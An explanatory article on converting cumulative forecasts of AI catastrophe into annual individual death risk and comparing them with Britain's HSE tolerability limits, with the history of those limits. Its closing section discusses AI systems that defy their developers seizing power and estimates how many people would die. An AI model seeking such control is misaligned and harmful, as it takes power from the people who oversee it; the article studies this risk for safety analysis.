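# Converting cumulative AI catastrophe probabilities into annual individual fatality risk

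## How a cumulative probability becomes an annual risk

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually express the worry as one probability over a long period, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Safety regulators instead estimate how likely a given hazard is to kill a given person in a single year, and compare that probability with a limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety in Britain, published two such limits in its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It considers a risk of death below one in a million per year broadly acceptable, and one above one in ten thousand per year intolerable if others impose it on the public.

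The forecast of 10 percent covers most of a century, while the limit of one in ten thousand covers one year, so the thousandfold ratio between them is meaningless until both are converted to the same period. The conversion is a short calculation that engineers, doctors and insurers have used for decades. Most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions.

A *cumulative probability* is the chance that an event happens at least once before a stated date or within a stated period, called the *time horizon*. *Individual risk* is the chance that a given hazard kills a given person, per year unless otherwise stated. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the individual risk from lightning as about one in ten million per year. It also defines risk itself more strictly, as the probability of a particular unwanted event, either within a stated period or as the outcome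 of a stated situation.

Many AI forecasts do not meet that definition. They are informally called *p(doom)*, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Depending on the speaker, "doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can be informative when its horizon, assumptions about deployment, evidence and endpoint are clear. Converting the probability to an annual risk requires the horizon, which forecasts often omit.

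### From survival to a yearly rate

It is easiest to work with the chance that nothing happens. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r. Getting through two years means getting through the first and then the second, so the chances multiply to (1 − r)². After T years the chance of having come through all of them is (1 − r)^T, and the cumulative probability P is the remainder:

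P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

To go the other way, subtract P from one, take the T-th root, and subtract the result from one again:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

This r is the *annualised risk*, the constant yearly risk that produces the given cumulative probability over its horizon. For 10% over 100 years, the chance of surviving the whole period is 0.9. The yearly chance of survival is the hundredth root of 0.9, about 0.99895, so r is 0.00105, or one in 950 per year. If "this century" means the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, r is 0.00142, or one in 700. The annualised risk in the opening example is therefore 10 to 14 times HSE's upper limit, provided that the catastrophe kills everyone.

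The formula works for any unit of time. The philosopher Thorstad applies it to centuries in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Over a billion years, or ten million centuries, almost any risk per century makes the cumulative risk practically one. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century has to stay below two in a million. An improvement that looks tiny in cumulative terms is therefore enormous per century, and Thorstad argues that people who quote only the cumulative figure mislead themselves about how large an improvement they are asking for.

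If the unit is arbitrary, it can also shrink. Cut each year into n equal slices and give each slice a risk of h/n. The chance of surviving T years is (1 − h/n)^(nT), and as the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−hT), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The quantity h is the *hazard rate*: the risk per unit of time at a given moment, for those who have survived until then. The continuous versions of the two formulas are

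P = 1 − e^(−hT) and h = −ln(1 − P)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this directly to AI. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulate to 0.12. With 0.12 in place of hT, the first formula gives a chance of about 11% that the catastrophe happens before the year is out. A probability of 75% corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.386. That number is above one, which would be absurd for a probability and is perfectly ordinary for a hazard.

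Hazard rates have a practical advantage in that they add, across time and also across separate sources of the same danger. Probabilities do not. Gan reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. One company sitting at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11%. Three such companies, if their dangers arose independently, would accumulate a hazard of 0.36 and a probability of 30%, where simple addition of the three yearly probabilities gives 34%. (Read as a risk of death, the 11% from a single company is more than a thousand times HSE's upper limit. Existential risk is not quite the same thing as death, though, and the catastrophe in Gan's own model is an irreversible loss of human control.)

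The yearly risk r is related to the hazard rate h by r = 1 − e^(−h). For a 10% probability over a century, both round to 0.00105. They differ noticeably only when the probability is high over a few years. A 90% probability over ten years gives a hazard rate of 0.23 per year but a yearly risk of 0.21. HSE states its limits as a risk of death per year, so r is strictly the figure to compare with them.

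### When plain division is close enough

Many people would skip all this and divide P by T. For small probabilities they would be right. The logarithm in the hazard formula expands into a series,

−ln(1 − P) = P + P²/2 + P³/3 + …

and division keeps only the first term. The first term it drops is P²/2, so the answer comes out too low by a fraction of roughly P/2: half a percent for a cumulative probability of 1%, five percent for one of 10%. Higher up, the later terms take over. The figures below all assume a horizon of 100 years.

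| Cumulative probability | Plain division, per year | Exact yearly risk | Hazard rate, per year | Division too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.00100 | 0.00105 | 0.00105 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.00200 | 0.00223 | 0.00223 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.00500 | 0.00691 | 0.00693 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.00900 | 0.02276 | 0.02303 | 60% |

For the 90% row, division gives an annual risk of 0.9%, but a hundred years at that risk produce a cumulative probability of only about 60%. A catastrophe can occur in a later year only if none occurred before it, so the annual risk must be higher than 0.9% for the total to reach 90%. If catastrophe within a century is certain, division gives 1% a year, which looks reassuring. The exact formula gives no usable answer in that case, because no constant annual risk below 100% produces certainty.

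*Earthquake Hazards 201*, a set of technical answers from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), recommends an approximation that needs no logarithm but is more accurate than dividing P directly by the number of years. It multiplies P by (1 + P/2) before dividing, which restores the second term of the series. The result is within half a percent of the exact one when P is 10%, within about one percent at 20%, and off by about ten percent at 50%.

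### The earthquake engineers' version

USGS seismic hazard maps show, for each place in the United States, the strength of ground shaking that has a stated probability of being exceeded over a stated number of years. The best-known version uses 10% in 50 years, which engineers also call the 475-year ground motion. The two labels are equivalent because the annual probability is −ln(0.9)/50, or about 0.0021, and its inverse is about 475. This inverse is the *return period*, the average number of years between occurrences. The probability is for shaking above a certain strength at a certain place, from any earthquake, and not for an earthquake of a certain size.

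USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* explains that 10% in 50 years was chosen partly out of habit, because it gave values similar to those California designers were already using in the 1970s. The same page converts 5% in 50 years to an annual probability by taking the logarithm of 0.95 and dividing by 50, which gives one in 975 per year. It adds that for probabilities below about 10%, simply dividing the probability by the number of years is accurate enough.

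Under the constant-risk model, a 475-year event is equally likely in every year, and the chance that it happens at least once in any 475 years is about 63%. Its return period can be misread as meaning that it happens on a schedule. The term "100-year flood" can be misread in the same way. It means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and in *100-year flood*, USGS prefers the percentage because it reminds people that one rare flood does not make the next one less likely. Someone who lives on such a floodplain for 50 years has a 39% chance of seeing at least one such flood.

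Scaling a probability in proportion to time causes errors over longer periods as easily as over shorter ones. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each 50-year period, the chance that ten periods pass without it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its chance of happening within 500 years is therefore 65%, not the 100% that multiplying by ten gives. Forecasts over different periods can also imply nearly the same annual risk. USGS notes that the annual probabilities for 2% in 50 years and 10% in 250 years differ by about 4%.

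Other fields use the same conversion. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of blood-clot prevention after hip and knee replacements, converts the two-year probability of a complication into a rate, then converts that rate into a one-year probability. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) applies the formula on a daily scale to the probability that attackers exploit a software flaw, and calls it the standard conversion from survival analysis.

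Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, also used the exponential formula to bound the risk of human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a natural extinction rate of 6.9 in 100,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−13.8), about one in a million. They therefore ruled out a natural risk above that rate, roughly one in 14,000 per year, and thought it likely to be below one in 87,000. Their method needs a long record of survival under the hazard in question, and our ancestors did not face AI, so its annual risk has to come from a forecast.

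### Break-even probabilities

Converting a regulatory limit into a cumulative probability is quicker than converting every forecast into an annual risk. Setting r to the limit in the first formula and choosing a horizon gives P, the *break-even probability*. This is the cumulative probability that equals the limit when spread evenly over the horizon. A forecast above it exceeds the limit. Horizons in the table start at the end of 2026.

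| Horizon | Years | Equals the lower limit (one in a million per year) | Equals the upper limit (one in ten thousand per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 10 | 0.0010% (1 in 100,000) | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) |
| To the end of 2050 | 24 | 0.0024% (1 in 41,700) | 0.24% (1 in 417) |
| Next 50 years | 50 | 0.0050% (1 in 20,000) | 0.50% (1 in 200) |
| To the end of 2100 | 74 | 0.0074% (1 in 13,500) | 0.74% (1 in 136) |
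| Next 100 years | 100 | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) | 1.0% (1 in 100) |

The rule of thumb is 0.01 percentage points per year of horizon for the upper limit and 0.0001 percentage points per year for the lower limit.

These numbers are small by the standards of the AI debate, where people tend to speak in whole percentages. A 1% probability of extinction by 2100 is already above the upper limit. An estimate of "less than 1%" could fall in any of HSE's three regions: intolerable, tolerable, or broadly acceptable. Placing the risk in the broadly acceptable region over the next hundred years requires more than 99.99% confidence that the catastrophe will not happen.

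A forecast of "one in ten thousand" can't be compared with the table's limits unless it states a time period. One in ten thousand *per year* is the upper limit, at the edge of what HSE would forbid, while one in ten thousand *per century* is almost exactly the lower limit, a risk that HSE would mostly leave alone.

The choice between the exact formula and plain division rarely affects whether a forecast exceeds a limit. The break-even figures are all 1% or less, and in that range division is off by at most about half a percent of the answer, so it can move a forecast across a limit only if the forecast was almost exactly on it. Division is badly wrong at 50% or 90%, but the risk there is so high that both methods put it far above the upper limit and differ only on how far.

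### Assumptions inside the conversion

The formula gives an answer for any P and T, even when that answer means very little. It relies on several assumptions that forecasters seldom state.

The first assumption is that the risk stays constant from year to year. If the risk varies, the hazard formula still gives the average rate over the interval, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, but the risk in any particular year can be far from that average.

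Uncertainty about the yearly rate also affects the conversion. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, an average of about 0.5%. Over a century, the first rate gives a cumulative probability of 63% and the second gives 1%, so the forecaster would report 32%. Converting 32% back gives an annualised risk of 0.39%, about a quarter below the forecaster's 0.5% for the coming year. The annualised figure is lower because, at the 1% rate, the catastrophe is increasingly likely to have already happened as the century goes on, so later years add less to the cumulative probability. In a discussion of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the same problem in nuclear war forecasts, readers asked how to recover an annual figure from someone else's long-run forecast. The reply was that there is no obviously good way without knowing the forecaster's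 model.

The conversion also treats the probability of the catastrophe as the probability that a given person dies in it. This is correct for sudden extinction but not for many of the outcomes that people count as doom, such as a permanent loss of control that leaves most of humanity alive.

The conversion also requires the start date of the forecast period. A 10% probability of catastrophe "this century" covers 100 years if stated in 2000 but 74 if stated at the end of 2026, which makes the annual risk about a third higher. Forecasts from several years ago pose another problem, because part of their horizon has already passed without a catastrophe.

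Finally, the formula does not account for conditions. Some forecasts apply only if somebody builds a superhuman AI, an event with its own probability and date. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of historical comparisons for the danger from artificial general intelligence, distinguishes annual risks, such as the yearly chance of extinction by asteroid, from risks attached to a one-time event, such as the chance that a given invention causes extinction. It estimates risk over ten years, over fifty years and per event separately. A per-event probability has no T, so converting it to an annual risk also requires a forecast of whether and when the event will happen.

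## Where the limits of one in a million and one in ten thousand come from

HSE's limits came out of a planning dispute over nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from such stations. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. HSE later recalled that this attitude was new. Experts had treated the size of industrial risks as a matter for themselves, and some said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk.

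HSE responded in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. Michael Barnes QC examined the document closely at a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and HSE took account of his findings in a 1992 revision. The derivation of the limits described below comes from that edition. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE extended the method from nuclear power to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, Britain's main workplace safety law. HSE had first consulted on a draft, and it reported that none of the more than 150 responses identified an area where the numerical criteria would cause difficulties.

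### The three regions

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, expect somebody to control it properly, and want it reduced further where possible. HSE added in 2001 that a risk can be tolerable even if some people would not agree to run it. If a forecast falls between the two limits, whoever creates the risk still has to keep justifying it.

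Above the upper limit, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. Below the lower limit, HSE regards the risk as insignificant and does not usually require further action to reduce it, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. The range between the limits is the *tolerable region*, where the operator must assess the risk using the best available scientific evidence, review it periodically, and keep it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

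ALARP is shorthand for a duty in the 1974 Act, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth can still be compulsory. In 1992 HSE expected this duty, rather than the upper limit, to keep the risk from most industrial plants "lower or much lower" than one in ten thousand.

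HSE chose this mixture because it found a flaw in each of the simpler rules. A rule that gives everyone the same right to protection sets a maximum risk, but in practice it can push regulators towards worst-case estimates that overstate the danger. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this problem but sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A rule that always requires the best available technology ignores cost. HSE gives the example of a furniture maker who has to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

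The framework applies the equal-protection rule above the upper limit and mainly the cost-benefit rule below it, and expects good technical practice throughout. The upper limit is therefore a judgement about how much risk nobody should have to bear, and the benefits of the activity have little influence on it. An argument that advanced AI will cure diseases or raise incomes can help justify a risk in the tolerable region, but counts for very little above the upper limit.

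### How HSE derived the numbers

HSE started with the highest risk of death that substantial groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, which it put at around one in 1,000 per year. This was roughly the risk of the more exposed jobs in dangerous industries, such as offshore oil, work at the mining face and roofing. Only fishermen and some small groups, including helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE conceded that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate precisely, but it adopted one in 1,000 per year as the highest risk that any large category of workers should face for a large part of their working lives.

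Barnes had suggested a different limit for workers, which capped the average risk across everyone at a plant at one in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard because the average depends on who is counted. An operator could lower it by including staff who never work with radiation.

HSE thought it clear that the maximum risk it should tolerate for any member of the public from any single large hazardous plant had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, which gives one in ten thousand. It also observed that people demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them than for risks they choose themselves. This is a good reason for a lower public limit, but it does not explain why the factor should be ten rather than five or fifty. HSE treated the factor as a judgement in both 1992 and 2001.

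After HSE had arrived at the limit, it noted as a coincidence ("as it happens") that the figure also matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE put road deaths at over 5,000 a year, which in a population of about 57 million is roughly one in 11,000. People sometimes think the limit came from this match, but a limit derived from traffic would have to fall whenever roads became safer, and HSE never tied its limit to road deaths in that way.

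For the lower limit, HSE looked for the level of risk below which it would no longer be reasonable to spend money on further improvements, as long as existing precautions stayed in place. It chose one in a million per year because that would add very little to the ordinary risks of life. This was about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home and a hundredth of the risk from traffic. HSE did not call a risk of this size negligible, but said it does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided they gain something from it and somebody is taking proper precautions.

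The table sets the limits beside the everyday risks that HSE listed in 1992.

| Risk of death per year | HSE's comparison | HSE's use of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups in risky industries such as mining | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Upper limit for the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations |
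| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home | Lower limit for workers and the public |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | None |

In 2001 HSE defended the lower limit by arguing that one in a million per year is tiny compared with people's overall background risk of death, which averages about one in a hundred per year over a lifetime. That average is a slightly odd comparison, because everyone dies once, so it must be roughly one divided by the length of a life, and most of it comes from old age.

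HSE's 1992 figures by age show more clearly how much the limits add to a person's existing risk. A man of 20 had a chance of about one in 1,100 of dying within the year. Adding one in a million raises that by a tenth of a percent, and adding one in ten thousand raises it by 11%. For a man of 60, whose chance was one in 65, adding one in ten thousand raises it by well under one percent. A hazard at the upper limit that threatens everybody equally therefore raises the risk of death by a much larger proportion for the young than for the old.

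### How much weight HSE puts on the limits

HSE warned in 2001 that the limits are guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and that they may need adapting to public concerns. It had proposed numbers only for risks of individual or multiple deaths. It also expected standards to change with time and place, and said that what a society tolerates may differ between peace and war.

HSE is less sure of the upper limit, because a hazard can be unacceptable even when the risk to each person is low. It said that it had no criterion for the upper limit as widely applicable as one in a million is for the lower one. A hazard may fall unfairly on children or the elderly, or the total risk across the population may be more than society will tolerate, which is why HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once.

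AI forecasts in whole percentages mostly bear on the upper limit of one in ten thousand per year, so the comparison depends on the less firm of the two limits. However, HSE's doubts about that limit are reasons to reject some risks below it, and they don't justify accepting risks above it.

HSE also said that the limits "rarely bite", for two reasons. First, hazards that expose individuals to such high risks almost always cause wider public concern, which often settles the matter before the limit is applied. Second, the limits were based on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries stay well below them. In 1999/2000 the death rate for workers was one in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), one in 21,438 in construction and one in 388,565 in services.

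If the worker limit is the highest risk that large groups accept, and the public limit is a tenth of that, both should fall as work becomes safer, but HSE left them unchanged. Those rates are averages over whole industries, while the 1992 figure described the most exposed groups within them, so the fall in risk may be smaller than it looks. Still, the limits partly reflect what people tolerated in the decade they were derived from, and HSE's figures for 1999/2000 give no reason to think that one in ten thousand is too strict.

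A risk below the lower limit may still call for regulatory action. Between 1994 and 1999, the use of gas killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in Great Britain, through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide. HSE nevertheless took enforcement action, because some of the deaths behind this average happened where landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money, often putting young tenants in danger.

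### Stricter figures for new hazards

Barnes wanted a tougher standard for the public as well as for workers. He proposed one in 100,000 per year as the limit of acceptable risk to any individual near the planned Hinkley Point station. HSE read this as a condition for approving that station, not as a rule for all industry, and kept one in ten thousand as the general maximum. But it adopted one in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve that level and that engineers could measure whether it had. HSE estimated that most people living near such a station would face a risk at or near one in a million, while a few might face a risk slightly above the benchmark.

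The same figure appears in HSE's advice on building near hazardous chemical plants. HSE advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments where a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed ten in a million (one in 100,000) per year. It does not object on safety grounds if the risk is below one in a million per year. If the risk is between these limits, it looks more closely at the size of the development, the number of people, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. HSE applies somewhat different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes.

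HSE explained that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safe. It also set the stricter standard for new reactors while designers could still meet it. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe concern systems that do not exist yet, so one in 100,000 is at least as natural a comparison as the general limit. Using it would divide the upper break-even probabilities by ten, to 0.1% over the next hundred years and 0.074% to the end of 2100. In the nuclear case, HSE was persuaded because builders could achieve the benchmark and inspectors could measure it. The analogy is weakest on this point, because it is far from clear that either is true of advanced AI.

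### Annual and lifetime limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency applies the same two numbers to lifetime risk, whereas HSE's limits are per year. The agency's National Contingency Plan, the regulation that governs the clean-up of hazardous waste sites, generally treats exposure to a carcinogen as acceptable if it adds between one in a million and one in ten thousand to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Converted to an annual risk over a 70-year lifetime, this range is about seventy times lower than HSE's.

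The top of the American range, one in ten thousand per lifetime, is 1.4 in a million per year, just above the lower British limit. The bottom of the range, one in a million per lifetime, is about one in 70 million per year, a seventh of the risk from lightning in HSE's table.

The American range is stricter still because it counts cases of cancer, not all of which are fatal, and uses an upper-bound estimate of the risk. British nuclear inspectors ask for a best estimate when they compare a risk with HSE's limits. An AI forecast could therefore meet one country's "one-in-a-million standard" and fail the other's. Comparing a cumulative probability directly with the American figures is less of a mistake than comparing it with the British ones, because the American figures also cover many decades.

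### The limits in 2026

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses nuclear sites in Britain, still builds on HSE's figures. Its inspectors have used ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), with minor revisions in 2020. In July 2026 ONR put a replacement out for consultation. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), restates HSE's limits for workers and the public and bases its approach to risk from all sources on them. For the risk that a radiation accident kills any given person on or off the site, it sets one in ten thousand per year as the "basic safety level" that an installation should meet, and one in a million per year as the "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek improvements.

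ONR says this framework has no legal status. Inspectors use it to decide where to concentrate and when to consider enforcement, but the operator's legal duty is still to keep risk ALARP. An existing facility above the basic safety level may keep running if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the facility or restricting its operations.

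The draft also covers short periods of unusually high risk, such as a difficult repair or the dismantling of an old facility. ONR permits them if the operator assesses and justifies them properly, but the justification should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer period. A similar objection applies to averaging AI risk over a century if the risk is concentrated in a few years of development.

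Some numbers in the draft do change. The consultation document that accompanies it (ONR 2026) lists four radiation doses below which inspectors would not look further, all of them higher than before. For a member of the public outside the site, the dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts per year. In 1992 HSE equated one millisievert a year with a yearly risk of death of about one in 20,000. On that conversion, the old dose corresponds to one in a million per year, which is HSE's lower limit, and the new dose to five in a million. Radiation scientists may now use a somewhat different conversion, but the risk per millisievert would have to fall to about a fifth of HSE's figure to cancel the increase. ONR therefore proposes to stop scrutinising routine exposure at a level of risk somewhat above HSE's lower limit, although it leaves the limit itself unchanged.

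In 2025 the British government set up a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper to build. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) described the brief as proposing radical reforms without compromising safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported the taskforce's complaint that the industry applies ALARP to one local risk after another and neglects the risks of building too little or too late. The taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define what risk is tolerable in the nuclear sector. It also recommended that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should normally count as ALARP already.

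That second recommendation would keep the lower limit at the same number but change its role. HSE's 2001 policy requires operators to take any reasonably practicable precaution even when the risk is below one in a million, whereas under the taskforce's proposal they would usually not have to do more. ONR's approach is already somewhat similar, because it instructs inspectors not to seek improvements below the regulatory focus level.

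In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets HSE's framework. The law firm Reed Smith, in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gave June 2026 as the panel's deadline and said the government also intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. That definition could matter more to operators than a change in either limit, because it would determine how much they must spend on safety inside the tolerable region. The government plans to legislate through a Nuclear Regulation Bill, which it announced in May with very little detail, according to barristers at 39 Essex Chambers in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026).

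The timetable has slipped. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The clarification of risk definitions was among the items more than 90 days late. ONR still aimed to publish its final principles in December 2026, and intends to update the risk framework once it has the panel's findings. Until then, one in ten thousand and one in a million per year remain the working figures in nuclear regulation. The panel's remit covers only the nuclear sector, so its findings would not by themselves change the limits HSE published in 2001 for other hazards.

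## From a forecast catastrophe to one person's death

Unless a forecast catastrophe would kill everybody, comparing it with HSE's limits also requires an estimate of the share of people who would die:

individual risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Each p is the probability of one possible outcome, and the s beside it is the share of people who die in that outcome. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum includes the same deaths twice. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 2% chance to AI killing everyone and a 10% chance to AI killing a fifth of humanity. Each outcome contributes two percentage points, so an average person's risk is 4%.

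Clancy (2024) applied this method to engineered pandemics in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. His source forecasts gave the chance of a pandemic above a certain size, so he had to assume that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that those killing between 10% and 99.9% kill 20%. For the period after advanced biology makes such attacks easier, he derived an annual risk of death per person of about one in 24,000 from superforecasters' answers (generalists with a strong record on short-term questions) and about one in 2,200 from biosecurity experts' answers. The same method works for AI, but the average death tolls may be very different.

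### What each definition implies about deaths

Extinction is the narrowest event that AI forecasters use. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. According to Hadshar's summary of its AI questions, the tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. That would leave fewer than one in a million people alive, so the share killed is effectively 1 and each person's risk equals the forecast. The exception is an extinction that happens because people stop having children, which need not kill anyone.

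Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability of a "catastrophe", in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. The share of people who die in such a catastrophe is between 0.1 and 1, so a person's risk is between a tenth of the forecast probability and the full probability.

A third definition covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace and colleagues used this wording in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reused it with the audience of a book talk. People could permanently lose control of their future and still live to old age, so some of these outcomes kill nobody.

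| Forecast event | Share of people killed | Individual risk, if the forecast is P |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | P |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 0.1 to 1 | Between P/10 and P |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 0 to 1 | Anywhere from 0 to P |

"Existential catastrophe" could belong in the first row or the last. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risk as the potential for extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, which doesn't specify how many people die. In a follow-up to the tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a much narrower definition that required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Shared among today's population, $1 trillion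 a year is about $125 per person. It is hard to see how most people could survive either kind of collapse, so a forecast using this definition is close to a forecast of death.

The same project also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. A fall in well-being isn't a death, so converting the combined probability into a risk of death requires knowing how much of that probability comes from fatal outcomes.

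### Putting bounds on the risk

Forecasts for two levels of severity narrow the range. Hadshar reports that AI experts in the tournament gave a median chance of 12% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and 3% that it would cause extinction. If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, the 12% includes the 3%, and the remaining 9% is the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors.

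If those catastrophes killed barely a tenth of people, a person's cumulative risk would be 3% + 9% × 0.1 = 3.9%. If they killed almost everyone, it would approach 3% + 9% = 12%. The risk from events of this size is therefore at least 3.9% and below 12%. The catastrophe forecast alone would have given a lower bound of 1.2%.

The 9% is approximate, because the difference between a group's two medians may not match the difference between a typical member's two answers. If a single forecaster's answers to both questions are available, subtracting one from the other avoids this problem.

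The risk's position within the bounds depends on the average share of people killed in a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Clancy's 20% for pandemics would give a risk of 4.8%. In a simple model where the chance of exceeding a given death toll halves whenever the toll doubles, disasters that kill between 10% and 100% of people kill about 26% on average, which would give 5.3%. An average of 50% would give 7.5%. All of these are well above 0.74%, the cumulative risk equivalent to HSE's upper limit through the end of 2100, so for this pair of forecasts the risk exceeds the limit despite the uncertainty about deaths.

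These figures are averages over all people. Hadshar reports that some forecasters doubted extinction because millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. If that is right, people in cities face more than the average risk from a partial catastrophe and people in remote places face less. Extinction would kill both groups, so the risk of dying from it doesn't depend on where a person lives.

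### Deaths that a catastrophe forecast leaves out

A forecast that counts only disasters above the 10% threshold understates a person's total risk from AI, and the omitted risk can be large enough to matter under HSE's limits. For example, a 20% chance, by 2100, of an AI-caused disaster that kills 1% of humanity adds 0.2 percentage points to a person's cumulative risk. Spread over 74 years, that is about one in 37,000 per year, which is inside the tolerable region and 27 times the lower limit.

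Covid-19 shows that a disaster can fall far below the catastrophe threshold and still put individual risk above the upper limit of one in 10,000 per year. Clancy cites an estimate by *The Economist* that it caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, when the world population was 7.91 billion. That is about one death per 800 people. If a year like that came once a decade, the average risk would be about one in 8,000 per year, still above the limit.

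The five-year window excludes some deaths too. Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden, "decisive" AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions and economies until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. If such disruptions killed 1.5% of people every year for twenty years, about a quarter of the original population would die. But fewer than 10% would die in any five-year period, so this would not have counted as a catastrophe in the tournament.

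### When AI takes control but people survive

By contrast, if a forecast includes disempowerment, treating the whole forecast as a risk of death overstates that risk, possibly by a lot. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses historical comparisons to estimate the chances of extinction and disempowerment. Depending on how the comparisons are combined, the average chance that artificial general intelligence causes extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%. The average chance that it gains control of the resources humans now hold is between 16% and 26%, at least four times as high.

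Converting a forecast of lost control into individual risk requires an estimate of how many people would die as a result. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a guess, though it describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Its estimate of the chance of extinction is about 25% if AI systems that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In the other 75% of cases, its estimate is that around 35% of people would die. The average share killed is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

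The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would take little of an AI's time or resources. Redwood Research estimates that sparing humans would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, probably less than a month, and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to prevent deaths from the expansion, though it would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover. The main disagreement is over whether the AI would have that preference. Redwood Research thinks this is about 85% likely, while a reader who commented on the post puts the probability at no more than 10–15%, which implies a much larger share of deaths.

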